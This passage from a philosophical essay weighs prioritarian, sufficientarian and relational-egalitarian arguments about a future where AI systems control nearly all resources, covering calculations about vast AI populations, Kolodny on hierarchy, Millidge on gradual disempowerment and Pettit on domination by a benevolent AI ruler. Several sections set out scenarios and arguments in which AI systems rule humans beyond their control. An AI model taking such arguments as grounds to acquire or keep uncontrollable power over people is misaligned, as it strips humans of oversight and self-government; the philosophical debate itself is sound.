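Now suppose instead that there are 10¹⁵ conscious AI systems, each at level 100, and that their welfare is proportional to their resources. The transfer lowers each of them to about 99. It improves the outcome if

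10¹⁰ × [*f*(99.9) − *f*(90)] > 10¹⁵ × [*f*(100) − *f*(99)]

Without any priority, the AI systems' total loss is about 10,000 times the humans' total gain. To find the *g* at which the two sides balance, we can substitute the formula for *f*, keep more decimal places and simplify:

1.1111ᵍ⁻¹ − 1.0011ᵍ⁻¹ = 100,000 × (1.01ᵍ⁻¹ − 1)

| *g* | Left side (human gain) | Right side (AI loss) |
|---|---|---|
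| 3 | 0.23 | 2,010 |
| 117 | 203,200 | 217,200 |
| 118 | 225,700 | 220,300 |

The sides are equal when *g* is about 117.7, so only a prioritarian with a *g* of roughly 118 or more would approve the transfer. At that value, a small benefit to someone at 90 counts about 250,000 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100, compared with 1.4 times as much at *g* = 3. The shape of the welfare curve makes little difference. With the logarithmic curve used earlier to compare allocations A and C, *g* would still have to be about 100.

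The number of AI systems matters far more than any ordinary choice of *g*. The next table gives the largest number of systems for which the transfer would still be an improvement.

| *g* | Largest number of AI systems |
|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 100 billion |
| 1 | 105 billion |
| 3 | 116 billion |
| 10 | 168 billion |
| 50 | 2.8 trillion |
| 118 | about 10¹⁵ |

With 50 billion AI systems, even a utilitarian would give humans the larger share, but with a trillion, a prioritarian would do so only if *g* were well above 10.

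Because AI systems can be copied, people disagree about how to count them. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that shutting down 999 of a thousand identical copies is more like closing spare browser tabs than killing 999 people. If 10¹⁵ running systems were copies of only ten billion distinct minds, and each mind counted once, the transfer would be right at any *g*. But Hendrycks's argument is about what an AI has reason to preserve, so it does not show that a thousand copies in pain are no worse than one.

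Priority makes so little difference in the main example because the humans are almost as well off as the AI systems. It makes a much bigger difference if humans are worse off or AI systems are better off. In each row below, 10¹⁵ AI systems still lose about 1% of their welfare, and humans' share of resources still rises from 0.01% to 1%.

| Human welfare before the transfer | Human welfare after | AI welfare before | *g* needed |
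|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.9 | 100 | 118 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 100 | 15 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 99.9 | 1,000 | 4.9 |

In the last row, each AI system loses ten times as much welfare as in the first, yet the case for the transfer is much stronger. When *g* is above 1, the lower weight on each unit of their welfare outweighs the larger loss. When *g* is 1, the two effects cancel, and when it is below 1, the case for the transfer is weaker when the AI systems are better off.

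A prioritarian therefore rejects premise 2 but may still accept the exclusion of humans from nearly all resources, depending on whether AI systems have welfare that counts, how many of them there are and how well off they are. The formula doesn't specify whose welfare counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature has mostly considered only human persons, leaving even non-human animals to future research. The calculation also assumes a fixed population. If the transfer meant creating 1% fewer AI systems instead of making each one slightly worse off, a prioritarian would first need a view about the value of lives that are never created.

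### When humans would owe resources to AI systems

AI systems as a group could hold 99.99% of all resources while many of them lived badly. A few might control all of that share and run billions of others as workers whose lives contained little of value. The Priority View would then support a transfer from humans to those workers.

Suppose that 50 billion such workers are at level 10, and that humans could raise each of them to 11 by giving up half of their own 0.01% share. Every human would fall from 90 to 81.8 on the curve above. Humans would lose about 82 billion units of welfare and the workers would gain 50 billion, so a utilitarian would want the humans to keep their share.

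At *g* = 1, only proportional changes matter. Going from 10 to 11 is a 10% increase, and so is going from 81.8 to 90, so each worker's gain counts as much as each human's loss. Since there are five workers for every human, the humans should give up half their resources.

It would be better still if the richest AI systems helped the workers instead, provided their loss of welfare mattered less than the humans' loss. But if they refused, the humans would still have reason to help, even though they control only a tiny share of resources and had no part in making the workers' lives bad. Under premise 2, by contrast, the workers would have a claim only if their threshold were above level 10, and someone would have to decide what counts as enough for an AI system.

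### Risks within one life

Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that prioritarians treat a risk to one person as if it were a conflict between two people. They first made the argument in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). Their later version adapts Nagel's case:

| | Healthy | Disabled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

In one version of the case, the two columns describe two children, Ann, who will stay healthy, and Ben, who will become disabled. In the other, they describe two equally likely futures for an only child, Cathy. If *g* is above about 0.2, the formula ranks the city higher in both versions. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this ranking for Ann and Ben, because moving to the suburb would help Ann at the expense of her worse-off brother. But the suburb is the better bet for Cathy, and nobody else's interests are at stake.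 They conclude that prioritarians ignore the unity of the individual, since the chance of a better life can compensate Cathy for the risk of a worse one, but Ann's better life can't compensate Ben for his worse one.

This disagreement affects how much humans should give up for a guarantee. Suppose they can accept a small share that gives everyone 90 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of putting everyone at 100 or at 81. The gamble averages 90.5, so each person can expect to do slightly better with it. A prioritarian considers the two options equally good at *g* = 1 and prefers the guarantee at any higher value. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's reasoning implies that humans should gamble if nobody else is affected, because no human would gain at another's expense.

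Parfit's reply in 2012 uses two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at level 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise the badly off one to 20 or the well-off one to 91. Raising the well-off one gives each man a slightly larger expected benefit, yet Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help the badly off one. Parfit points out that Tom's prospects would be the same if Ted did not exist. If Tom turned out to be at 10, he could complain, with or without Ted, that we had bet on his being at 80. If his expected benefit doesn't answer that complaint when Ted exists, it is hard to see why it would when Tom is alone.

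Some prioritarians instead apply *f* to each person's expected welfare rather than her actual welfare. They would then choose the suburb for Cathy, but they face a different problem. Suppose a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20. Each has an expected welfare of 50, so on this version of prioritarianism the toss is no worse than giving both of them 50 for certain. Yet the toss is sure to leave one person at 80 and the other at 20, which is worse by prioritarian standards than both having 50.

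*Prioritarianism* (2019) accepts that decisions for one person differ morally from decisions that set people against each other, but explains the difference by autonomy. A person's attitude to risk matters when only her life is at stake, and a prioritarian can weigh that attitude as well as welfare. On this account, if humans wanted to gamble on a larger share, that preference would give them a reason to gamble, which the formula leaves out. The reason would be weaker in a permanent settlement, because most of the people affected would be descendants who had not chosen the gamble.

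*A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) shows that the problem also arises with more than one person. Prioritarians sometimes have to recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers total welfare and gives everyone worse prospects. In a simple case, two people are equally likely to be both at 10 or both at 100. If they are at 10, the act gives one of them, picked at random, 8 more units. If they are at 100, it takes 10 units from one of them, also picked at random. Each person loses half a unit on average, and the act creates inequality either way, but the formula favours it at *g* = 1 because the gain would come when they were badly off. A prioritarian can defend the act as insurance against the worse outcome, though it helps only one of the two people it is meant to protect.

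### Many small benefits against one large loss

Because the formula adds up benefits, enough tiny ones can outweigh any loss. At *g* = 1, a rise from 99.99 to 100 for each of 22,000 AI systems outweighs one human's fall from 90 to 10. If all ten billion humans fell from 90 to 10, a gain of 0.003 units for each of 10¹⁵ AI systems would make up for it. At *g* = 3, each system would have to gain about 0.05 units, which is still trivial.

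This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that giving priority to the worse off would protect the guarantee, because such a world would be acceptable under the formula even though humans would be by far the worst off in it.

One response is to give the worse off absolute priority, but this faces Knight's objection to lexical priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Darsh, who has a serious chronic illness and also gets headaches. A pill could either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure thousands of others who have the same illness without the headaches. A rule that always puts the worst-off person first would give the pill to Darsh.

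A prioritarian could instead compare claims one at a time, so that no AI system's claim to 0.003 units could outweigh a human's claim to 80. This would protect humans, but it gives up the addition that the formula depends on. It also makes the number of people irrelevant where it seems to matter, as in a choice between curing one person and curing a thousand equally ill people.

The remaining option is to use prioritarianism only to judge which outcomes are better, and to add separate limits on what anyone may do to bring them about. AI systems could then have a duty not to take away people's good lives, even to bring about a better outcome. This duty protects humans most clearly if they already own their share of resources. If they live on what AI systems choose to provide, ending the supply might count as withholding a benefit rather than taking something away, and the duty might not forbid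 it.

### Priority among the very well off

Crisp uses the Beverly Hills case to question whether the worse off should have priority when everyone is very well off. But the case is an objection only to extreme versions of prioritarianism. It has 1,000 times as many Super-rich people as Rich ones, so under the formula the wine should go to the Rich only if *g* is above about 59. With an ordinary value of *g*, a prioritarian would agree with Crisp and give the wine to the Super-rich.

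They still disagree when the groups are the same size and the benefits are equal. At *g* = 1, a small benefit to someone at 80 counts 12.5% more than the same benefit to someone at 90, while Crisp thinks it counts no more. A prioritarian can reduce the difference by choosing a function that is almost straight at high levels of welfare. The prioritarian then accepts most of Crisp's point without a threshold at which priority suddenly stops.

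The concession weakens humans' claims. If their lives are already so good that extra benefits to them have almost no special weight, the division of resources depends mostly on who would gain more welfare in total, as it does for a utilitarian. The prioritarian case for a larger human share is then strong only if AI systems are few or have little or no welfare.

### Control counts only through welfare

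The formula does not include who controls what. If everyone's welfare is the same in two futures, a prioritarian of this kind ranks them equally, even if humans control the galaxies in one and have no say over them in the other.

Control can still matter indirectly, because it might help people secure other things they need or be part of what makes a life go well. If having a say in civilisation's course raised each human's wellbeing from 90 to 92, those two units would count the same as two units from better health or a longer life. Small benefits to enough AI systems could outweigh them too.

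Parfit mentions that inequality can put some people in the power of others, but he treats this as an effect of inequality, separate from the question of whether inequality is bad in itself. Otsuka and Voorhoeve likewise set aside domination and stigma before comparing equality with priority, because egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about whether inequality is objectionable for any further reason. If a person objects to living under another's power even when it does not lower her welfare, prioritarians cannot express her complaint in their formula.

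## Living as equals when almost all resources are out of reach

The objection to living under another's power is central to relational egalitarianism, but the prioritarian formula leaves it out. If relational egalitarians are right, the sufficientarian defence of a future run by AI may fail at its third premise, that no complaint about humans' standing is strong enough to condemn the outcome.

### Anderson's threshold

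Much of the current debate goes back to Elizabeth Anderson's "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). Anderson attacked luck egalitarianism, the view that people should have equal shares except where their own choices have made the shares unequal. Luck egalitarians would compensate people for having little talent, and Anderson thought a state that did so would be pitying them when it owed them respect. Movements against caste, racism and the subjection of women instead opposed social orders that ranked some people above others and let the higher ranks command, exclude or despise the lower.

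In Anderson's view, people are equals when each accepts that she must justify her actions by principles the others can accept, and nobody has to grovel to be heard. To live this way, a person must be able to escape oppressive relationships and to function in three roles. As a human being, she needs food, shelter, medical care and the freedom to think and move. As a participant in the economy, she needs an education, a free choice of occupation and fair pay. As a citizen, she needs political rights, the use of public places and the ability to appear in public without shame.

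These requirements set a threshold, so Anderson's view is partly a form of sufficiency. An American has to be able to read English to stand as an equal, but doesn't have to understand obscure literary theory. For a few goods, such as votes, having enough means having as many as everyone else. Once everyone has these capabilities throughout their lives, Anderson is not much troubled by differences in income, as long as the rich cannot easily turn their money into status or political influence.

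So Anderson would not object to AI systems merely for having 10,000 times as much as humans, but she would object if their holdings gave them a higher rank. Humans with excellent lives could still fall below her threshold as citizens if AI systems made the laws, and as participants in the economy if nobody needed their work. Anderson defends many of workers' claims on the grounds that everyone in a modern economy jointly produces everything. The basketball player Michael Jordan, for example, could not have scored so often if nobody had swept the court. Humans would contribute nothing to production in an economy that AI systems ran by themselves, so they would have to base their claims on citizenship, or simply on being human. If AI systems supported them out of pity for their feeble abilities, Anderson could make the same complaint she makes against the luck egalitarians.

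### Scheffler and Kolodny on hierarchy

Samuel Scheffler begins with close relationships such as marriage. He thinks two people relate as equals only if each is disposed to give the other's strong interests as much weight as her own in their decisions (Bengtson and Munch 2024, *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*). On this view, if a couple always puts the husband's interests first, the two don't relate as equals, even if the wife lives very well.

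Suppose AI systems could enclose the Sun with solar collectors, but humans want to keep the sky as it is. The systems might give this interest its full weight and leave the Sun alone, in which case they would have the disposition Scheffler describes. Humans might have it too, but they would never get to use it, because the AI systems would decide by themselves. Scheffler is describing people who decide together, so this arrangement would not fit his description, however considerate the AI systems were.

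Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) explains what makes such a ruler a superior. In a 2024 summary of the book, Kolodny argues that people object to being beneath others in a social hierarchy, and that neither fair distribution nor natural rights can explain this objection. According to Wilson's 2024 review of the book, a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. Regard here means favourable treatment, such as courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests.

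Many inequalities of this kind are harmless. Kolodny explains why by listing "tempering factors" that make an inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. These factors are useful for judging rule by AI.

| Tempering factor | Everyday example | Rule by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The inequality is temporary | A juror's power ends with the trial | It is permanent |
| People can escape it | An employee can resign | AI systems control almost everywhere humans could go |
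| It covers few matters | A referee rules only on the game | Possible, if AI systems leave human affairs alone |
| The parties are equals in another relationship | A general and a private each have one vote | Possible, if AI systems and humans are fellow citizens |
| Officials have only the discretion their job needs | A tax inspector cannot set tax rates | Depends on how developers build the systems |
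| Everyone subject to the power has equal influence over it | Voters choose the government | Humans have no influence over the division of resources |

### From control of resources to inferiority

These ideas support an argument against the future in which AI holds nearly everything:

1. Whoever controls nearly all resources controls many of the options that other people have.
2. If that control is permanent and nobody can hold its holder to account, the people under it are the holder's inferiors.
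3. Making people inferiors wrongs them, even if they are comfortable.

Thomas Scanlon gives the best-known defence of the first step. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), he distinguishes several objections to inequality, including that it can give some people unacceptable control over others' lives. In an earlier lecture, he describes how very rich people can often decide what gets produced, what jobs exist and what a town is like to live in. The objection about control applies even if everyone in the town earns a good living.

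John Rawls made a similar point about whole economies in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he rejected welfare-state capitalism, which may guarantee a decent minimum but lets a small class own nearly all the productive assets. He thought that class would also come to control much of political life. One alternative he favoured was property-owning democracy, in which the state spreads capital and education widely from the start so that citizens can manage their own affairs without depending on later payments. A future in which AI systems own the productive assets and give humans a generous income looks like the arrangement Rawls rejected, with AI systems in place of the small class.

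The more humans want from the AI systems' share of the universe, the more control that share gives the AI systems over them. Suppose a landowner has 9,999 of an island's 10,000 hectares, including the beach and the harbour. The villagers live on the last hectare, where the landowner delivers free food. They need the landowner's permission to fish, to leave or to build houses for their grown children. If the 9,999 hectares were on a different island that no villager wanted to visit, the landowner would have no such control. Humans with 400,000 galaxies might rarely want anything from outside them. People confined to Earth would be much more like the villagers, because AI systems would decide whether anyone could leave.

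The second step depends on the tempering factors. Kolodny thinks people are not subordinate to officials if they share equal control of a body that controls those officials. Wilson explains that this control has to let people choose who holds office, overrule decisions and give directions that officials follow. AI systems that answered to humans in this way would be civil servants. The scenario rules out such control for nearly all resources, but it leaves open who governs human towns.

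A defender of AI rule can point to the other factors, since a well-built AI system might keep to its rules more strictly than any human official and give equal consideration to everyone it governed. Kolodny allows that factors short of democracy might be enough to make a state acceptable. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, notes that this departs from Kolodny's earlier work and deserves much fuller discussion. But the AI's discretion would be hard to limit when no human could find out whether it had exceeded that discretion, or do anything about it.

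The third step is the hardest to establish. Kolodny supports it by imagining an ideal state that treats everyone fairly and uses force only to defend people's rights. Its subjects have no claim to be better off, and the state does not violate their bodies or property. Yet most people think the state still owes its subjects a justification for ruling them. Kolodny concludes that the objection is to some people being above others. Humans who live well under AI with a secure guarantee are in much the same position as these subjects, so they would have the same complaint.

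Sharp finds this objection powerful but incomplete. Claims to a better life rest on familiar interests, such as flourishing, but Kolodny does not say what interest the claim against inferiority rests on. Someone could therefore conclude that no one has a valid complaint against the ideal state. Sharp suggests that the objection might rest on the damage hierarchies do to people's agency and flourishing, or on the respect that agents deserve.

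If hierarchy is wrong because of the damage it does, the scenario's guarantee of a good life answers most of the objection. Scheffler writes that inegalitarian societies compromise human flourishing, limit freedom, corrupt relationships, undermine self-respect and "inhibit truthful living". A life without self-respect or decent relationships is not a good one, so the scenario already excludes most of these harms. It may not exclude the last, because people could live happily with a false idea of their own worth. Bengtson and Munch develop this harm into an argument that justice requires moral equals to relate as equals because otherwise they would not be living in truth. They reject the argument because false beliefs, such as a misunderstanding of nuclear physics, are not in general unjust.

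The third step therefore rests mainly on respect, or on the idea that inferiority is objectionable in itself. Many people would say that something is wrong if a well-paid butler could never leave his master's house, even if the master were always kind and the butler were happy. Part of this reaction may come from knowing how masters with that much power usually behave, and a perfect guarantee would remove that worry. Many people would still have a real objection, but it is weaker than the objection to ordinary servitude.

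### Relating as sufficients

Some philosophers think justice may require less than equal standing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen introduced relational sufficientarianism in 2018, though he criticises sufficientarian views. Bengtson and Nielsen's *Relational Justice* develops the idea into a theory in which a just society requires people to treat and regard one another as having sufficiently high standing. On their account, this means recognising other people's dignity and giving their lives as much moral weight as one's own, but it does not require everyone to have the same social rank.

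Bengtson and Nielsen imagine a society of equals that will change in one of two ways. In one, everyone treats everyone, including themselves, as undignified beasts. In the other, people respect one another's dignity, but educated people keep others out of their clubs and beautiful people pity plain ones. Only the first society is equal, but the second is clearly better, so equality is worth little when everyone is despised.

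They distinguish three versions of the theory. The strongest is incompatible with relational egalitarianism, much as the negative thesis is incompatible with distributive equality. The second resembles the shift thesis, and the third sets different requirements for different kinds of relationship. They favour a combined view, in which some relationships must be equal and others need only be sufficient. For example, a university teacher and her student do not have to be equals in the classroom.

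If justice requires only sufficient standing, AI systems could rule humans without injustice as long as they respected them and gave their lives full weight. Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Could Friends of Relational Autonomy be Relational Sufficientarians Rather than Relational Egalitarians?*, also denies that people have to relate as equals to be autonomous. On a view that combines sufficiency and equality, whether such rule is unjust depends on whether AI systems are more like a teacher or like fellow citizens. A teacher has authority over a few subjects until the course ends, while AI systems would have permanent authority over much more. That makes equality the more plausible requirement, at least for laws that bind humans.

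A sufficientarian about resources can accept this and still hold that people with enough have no complaint about their shares. Harting argues in *Distributive sufficiency, inequality-blindness and disrespectful treatment* that when critics accuse sufficientarians of ignoring inequality, their real concern may be unequal relationships, which sufficientarians can take into account in several ways. The sufficientarian would then accept premise 2 of the original argument and reject premise 3.

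### Whether an AI system can be a social superior

Kolodny's theory may not apply to AI. *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny 2022) describes the claim as one against inferiority to "another natural individual". His complaint against the state is that, without its "robes and badges", it consists of other people. If an AI system has no mind, living under its control might be less like living under a king than like living beside a dangerous river, which can drown people without being their superior.

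Suppose a city replaces its officials with an unconscious program that issues the same orders and enforces them in the same way. On this view, residents still have human superiors if humans control the program. If nobody can control it or turn it off, they have no superiors. Kolodny's complaint then disappears just when the power over them has become impossible to challenge. Some people will welcome this result, since they would rather obey a machine than a neighbour. Others will take it as a sign that the theory draws the line in the wrong place, because the program, unlike a river, gives orders, hears appeals and decides whose interests come first.

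The answer also depends on whether inequality lies in how people regard each other or in how they treat each other. Relational egalitarians commonly say that equals must do both as equals. An unconscious system cannot regard anyone as inferior. But Bengtson and Munch doubt that regard matters by itself. They describe Connor, a racist who believes that Black people are inferior but never lets this affect how he acts or deliberates. They find that none of the usual arguments for relational equality shows that he commits an injustice, and suggest that relational egalitarians could require only equal treatment.

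On that view, an AI system that gave human interests a tenth of the weight of its own goals would treat humans as inferiors whether or not it was conscious. This seems right for systems that reason and negotiate, but less convincing for simpler systems closer to a thermostat. But Connor has a mind, so his case doesn't settle whether something without one can treat people as inferiors in the relevant sense.

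In *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)*, Bengtson proposes that a relation can be equal, unequal or "non-unequal". Humans and unconscious AI might have this third kind of relation. Nobody would then be subordinate, but humans would also lack the good of sharing decisions with an equal.

### Equal relations and equal moral status

If AI systems are conscious, they may matter morally more or less than humans do. Lippert-Rasmussen's main reason for relating as equals is that people are moral equals, and relating as equals honours that fact. This reason seems not to apply between humans and AI systems if they are not moral equals.

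Philosophers have faced the same problem with animals. Magaña and Cass, in *Relational equality and the status of animals*, describe three obstacles to extending relational equality to them. Animals cannot treat humans as equals in return, they seem to have no sense of self-worth that inferior treatment could damage, and many philosophers deny that animals are humans' moral equals. Under AI rule, humans would be in the animals' place, but the first two obstacles would be much smaller, because humans can talk and bargain with AI systems and know when they are treated as inferiors.

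The third obstacle remains. In *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) argue that relational equality does not imply moral equality. If they are wrong, one alternative is Magaña and Cass's proposal, on the blog Justice Everywhere, that animals should have a social status in proportion to their moral status. Applied to AI, this view would protect humans from contempt but not from subordination, since it would give AI systems a higher rank if they mattered much more than humans.

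Higher intelligence would not by itself show that AIs matter more than humans. Humans differ in ability too, and most people still consider them moral equals. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers the possibility that moral standing depends on passing a threshold in some capacity. If so, beings far above the threshold would still be humans' equals. To be superior, they would need so much more of that capacity that it made a difference in kind, or a new capacity that humans cannot conceive of. Even with the same formal status, they might deserve more weight in practice because of their richer experiences.

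If AI systems and humans are moral equals, moral rank does not entitle the systems to rule. But equality would not necessarily give humans much power. Suppose ten billion humans and 10¹⁵ AI systems share a democracy, with one vote each. Humans would have about 0.001% of the votes. They could lose every vote about the cosmic endowment without being anyone's inferiors, because each human would have as much influence as each AI system. A relational egalitarian could accept this arrangement if the systems were separate individuals who listened to human arguments. If they were copies that always voted alike, humans would in effect be living under a single ruler.

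### Equality among humans, and a few humans who own the AI

If AI systems exclude all humans equally, that exclusion doesn't rank any human above another. Humans could govern their towns democratically and live as equals in them. This equality is worth having, but it doesn't answer the complaint that AI systems would still rank above humans. Sharp considers the objection that a bondsman remains a bondsman even if he and a million others can elect their next master. New ranks could also appear among humans if AI systems gave some people more influence than others, as kings did with courtiers.

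Equality across generations is harder to describe. *Relational egalitarianism is not about egalitarian relationships* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, discusses Jonathan Quong's objection that people whose lives do not overlap cannot have a relationship. The post concludes that relational egalitarianism can survive only if it is not really about relationships. If Quong's objection holds, people born long after a generation handed control to AI could not say that generation had treated them as inferiors. They could still complain about the AI systems, which might last for millions of years and so overlap with every later human generation.

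The complaint is clearest if a few humans own the AI systems. Suppose that 1,000 people control 99.99% of the reachable galaxies and everyone else lives well on the rest. Each owner has about four million galaxies, while the others have one for every 20,000 people. Because the owners are human, the doubts about whether AI can be a superior don't apply.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks this danger deserves more attention than AI escaping human control. He suggests that the superintelligent yogurt that takes over the United States in a cartoon is better understood as a human elite with new forms of power. Once AI and robots replaced workers and soldiers, elites could undo public education and other reforms, refuse to fund a basic income and withdraw into "isolated palace households". Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, with most people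 becoming miserable and perhaps even dying.

This variant is less severe because everyone has a guaranteed good life, but it still fails most of the tests for a tempered hierarchy. Sharp reports that Kolodny's theory requires limits on inequality of wealth because the rich can convert wealth into influence. This variant is also easier to correct than rule by AI, since a government could break up the owners' holdings without taking anything from a being that might need it more. So two futures with the same human welfare and the same human share of resources can deserve different verdicts, depending on who is at the top.

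### People who already control almost nothing

Beren Millidge, in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad*, doubts that most people would lose much. Someone with an ordinary job today has no influence over the economy, and her employer could easily replace her. Her vote almost never changes an election. Algorithms she doesn't understand choose what she watches, and distant researchers decide which technologies she will live with. Yet she is usually reasonably happy, finds meaning in her family and hobbies, and doesn't want to control the universe. Millidge asks why it should matter to her whether the bankers, bureaucrats and engineers who shape her life are humans or AI systems, especially if AI systems would govern better.

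This is a strong argument about welfare. As an argument about standing, it measures the wrong thing. Millidge considers how much influence a person has, while relational egalitarians ask whether others have more. The two can come apart completely, as in a country of 100 million people:

| | An ordinary person's share of influence | Largest share anyone else has |
|---|---|---|
| Equal democracy | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |
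| 1,000 rich donors have half of all influence | 0.0000005% | 0.05% |
| AI rule | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, an ordinary person's tiny share has halved, and she would probably not notice. But each donor now has 100,000 times as much influence as she does. The three rows are nearly the same by Millidge's measure, but by Kolodny's, the first is a society of equals and the other two are hierarchies.

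Millidge could reply that actual democracies look more like the second row than the first. That is true, but it gives relational egalitarians a reason to reform those democracies rather than accept something less equal. Millidge also points out that nobody today controls everything. A technology billionaire may shape a technology but have little influence over culture, and a powerful politician may affect parts of the economy but be powerless over technological or cultural change. This makes present inequalities easier to live with, because people under someone's power in one part of life can often turn to somebody else in another. If AI systems together controlled nearly all resources, humans might have nobody else to turn to.

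The comparison is more favourable to AI for people who live under dictators. They already have superiors they cannot remove, and an AI ruler that respected them and kept them well off would improve both their welfare and their treatment. But they would lose the chance that the dictatorship would one day fall and leave them free to govern themselves.

### Standing at the cost of wealth

Critics can also charge relational egalitarians with making everyone poorer for the sake of standing. Humans could avoid having AI superiors by never building advanced AI, or by destroying the resources that gave it power. Suppose that they can choose between three futures, with these levels of human welfare:

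| | Human welfare | Humans' standing |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 60 | No AI above them |
| AI systems hold 99.99% and decide everything that matters | 95 | Inferiors |
| AI systems hold 99.99% but need humans' agreement on matters that affect them | 94 | Equals in those matters |

The third option shows why the charge often fails. Relational egalitarians object to control that nobody can challenge, and changing who decides can reduce that control without destroying any resources. Anderson accepts large differences in wealth as long as they do not become differences in rank. Rawls's remedy would take more from the AI systems, since it would give humans productive assets of their own, but it would not destroy anything either.

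The charge is much stronger if the third option is impossible. The 35 units between the first future and the second might include a cure for every fatal childhood disease, and few parents would give that up to avoid having a superior. Kolodny's view does not require them to, since people also have claims to a better life, which might outweigh the claim against inferiority. Rawls would be stricter, because he gave basic liberties priority over economic gains in any reasonably prosperous society. But he was thinking of societies choosing between more and less income, not ones where millions of children's lives were at stake.

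Even people who chose the second future for these reasons could still object to their standing in it. If AI systems later became able to share decisions with humans without significant drawbacks, humans would have a claim to take part, even if they were already comfortable.

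## Rule by a benevolent AI, and whether consent makes it acceptable

People who live comfortably under AI rule might object that they are unfree, which is a different complaint from objecting that they rank below their ruler. To test this objection, suppose that the AI systems are reliably kind, govern well and will never abuse their power. Any objection that remains is then to the power itself.

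### The kindly master

On one account, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Isaiah Berlin, who defended a version of it in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom. An AI that let people live as they pleased would be such a despot, and humans might be freer under it than under any government today.

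The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects this account in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks a slave whose kind master lets her do whatever she likes is still unfree, even though nobody interferes with her, because she can act only as long as he permits it. His later example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and forbids her almost nothing except macaroons, but nineteenth-century law would let him forbid much more. Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, which a person has only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will.

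In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The question then is whether the people subject to a power control how its holder uses it. Interference and domination can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Humans control how the AI uses its power | Humans do not control it |
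|---|---|---|
| The AI interferes | It enforces a quarantine that voters ordered and can end | It closes a town for reasons of its own |
| The AI does not interfere | It holds emergency powers that voters can withdraw | It lets everyone do as they like, as a kindly master would |

Someone who defines freedom as non-interference thinks freedom is lost in the top row, while Pettit thinks it is lost in the right-hand column. His example for the top left cell is a drinker who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When she demands it that evening, the friend refuses. He is interfering, but on her instructions, and she can have the key the next day.

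Pettit's main argument against Berlin is that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a subject could become free by charming whoever had power over her, even though fawning on the powerful is what unfree people typically have to do. This argument has less force against a perfectly reliable AI, which would treat people well whether they flattered it or not. Pettit would have to rely on the fact that people would still live by its permission.

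His definition covers only choices that people are in a position to make, so AI systems do not dominate anyone merely by owning a galaxy that no human could have reached. They do dominate humans if they can overrule what humans do in human territory, and humans are then equally unfree whether that territory is Earth alone or 400,000 galaxies.

### A power that the AI will never use

Suppose now that the AI could interfere with humans, but that its constitution, meaning the basic principles it acts on, permanently rules this out.

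Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, would see no loss of freedom here. They say that a master makes people less free to the extent that he is likely to interfere. If a subject has 1,000 options and the master could close 500 of them, she loses 50 options on average if there is a 10% chance that he will do so, 0.0005 if the chance is one in a million, and none if there is no chance. For Pettit, all 500 depend on the master's will, however unlikely he is to close them. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule everyone around him, but who loathes tyranny and goes to live alone in a cave. If the giant's power alone made his neighbors unfree, they would become free only when he died, which is hard to believe.

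Nesov's comparison with physics supports the same conclusion, since an AI whose restraint was as dependable as a law of nature might be no more of a master than gravity is. Pettit agrees that nature does not dominate people. A storm that blocks the road limits what a traveller can do with her freedom, but it does not subject her to anyone's will. An AI, however, has goals and acts on them. That may be enough for domination on Pettit's view, since he thinks companies and states can dominate people. The AI might therefore not need to be conscious, although Kolodny's account of social hierarchy seems to require consciousness.

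The disagreement depends partly on what "could interfere" means. Suppose an AI operates a dam above one town and could flood it, but its values make that unthinkable. Above a second town, engineers have welded the floodgates shut. Both towns will stay dry forever, but only the first has someone who could flood it. Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases where people cannot bring themselves to do something, as when a parent is unable to harm her child even though nothing outside her prevents it. If the AI's values bind it that tightly, it may be as unable to flood the first town as if those floodgates were welded shut too.

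But it also matters who can amend the AI's constitution. If the AI can, it still holds back only by choice. If humans can, they control the AI's power and Pettit has no objection. If nobody can, the constitution is most like a law of nature, except that somebody wrote it and could have written something else, so later generations would live under the will of whoever wrote it.

An AI that governs also needs discretion. People can learn a fixed rule, such as one that forbids AI systems to enter the solar system, and plan around it as they plan around the tides. But a government has to settle questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether parents may enhance an embryo's mind or whether a town may secede. Under a constitution that requires the AI to act for people's good, the AI would decide these questions. The comparison with physics is therefore fairly good for AI systems that hold the other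 galaxies and leave humans alone, but poor for those that run human society.

### Whether anyone can escape domination

Critics object that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody has ever been free of it. A passer-by could push someone under a train, and generals could stage a coup. Pettit's remedy is to have citizens control the state, but Thomas Simpson argues in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that this recreates the problem. Any group of citizens large enough to control the state is also large enough to oppress everyone else, and only the group's own choices stop it from doing so.

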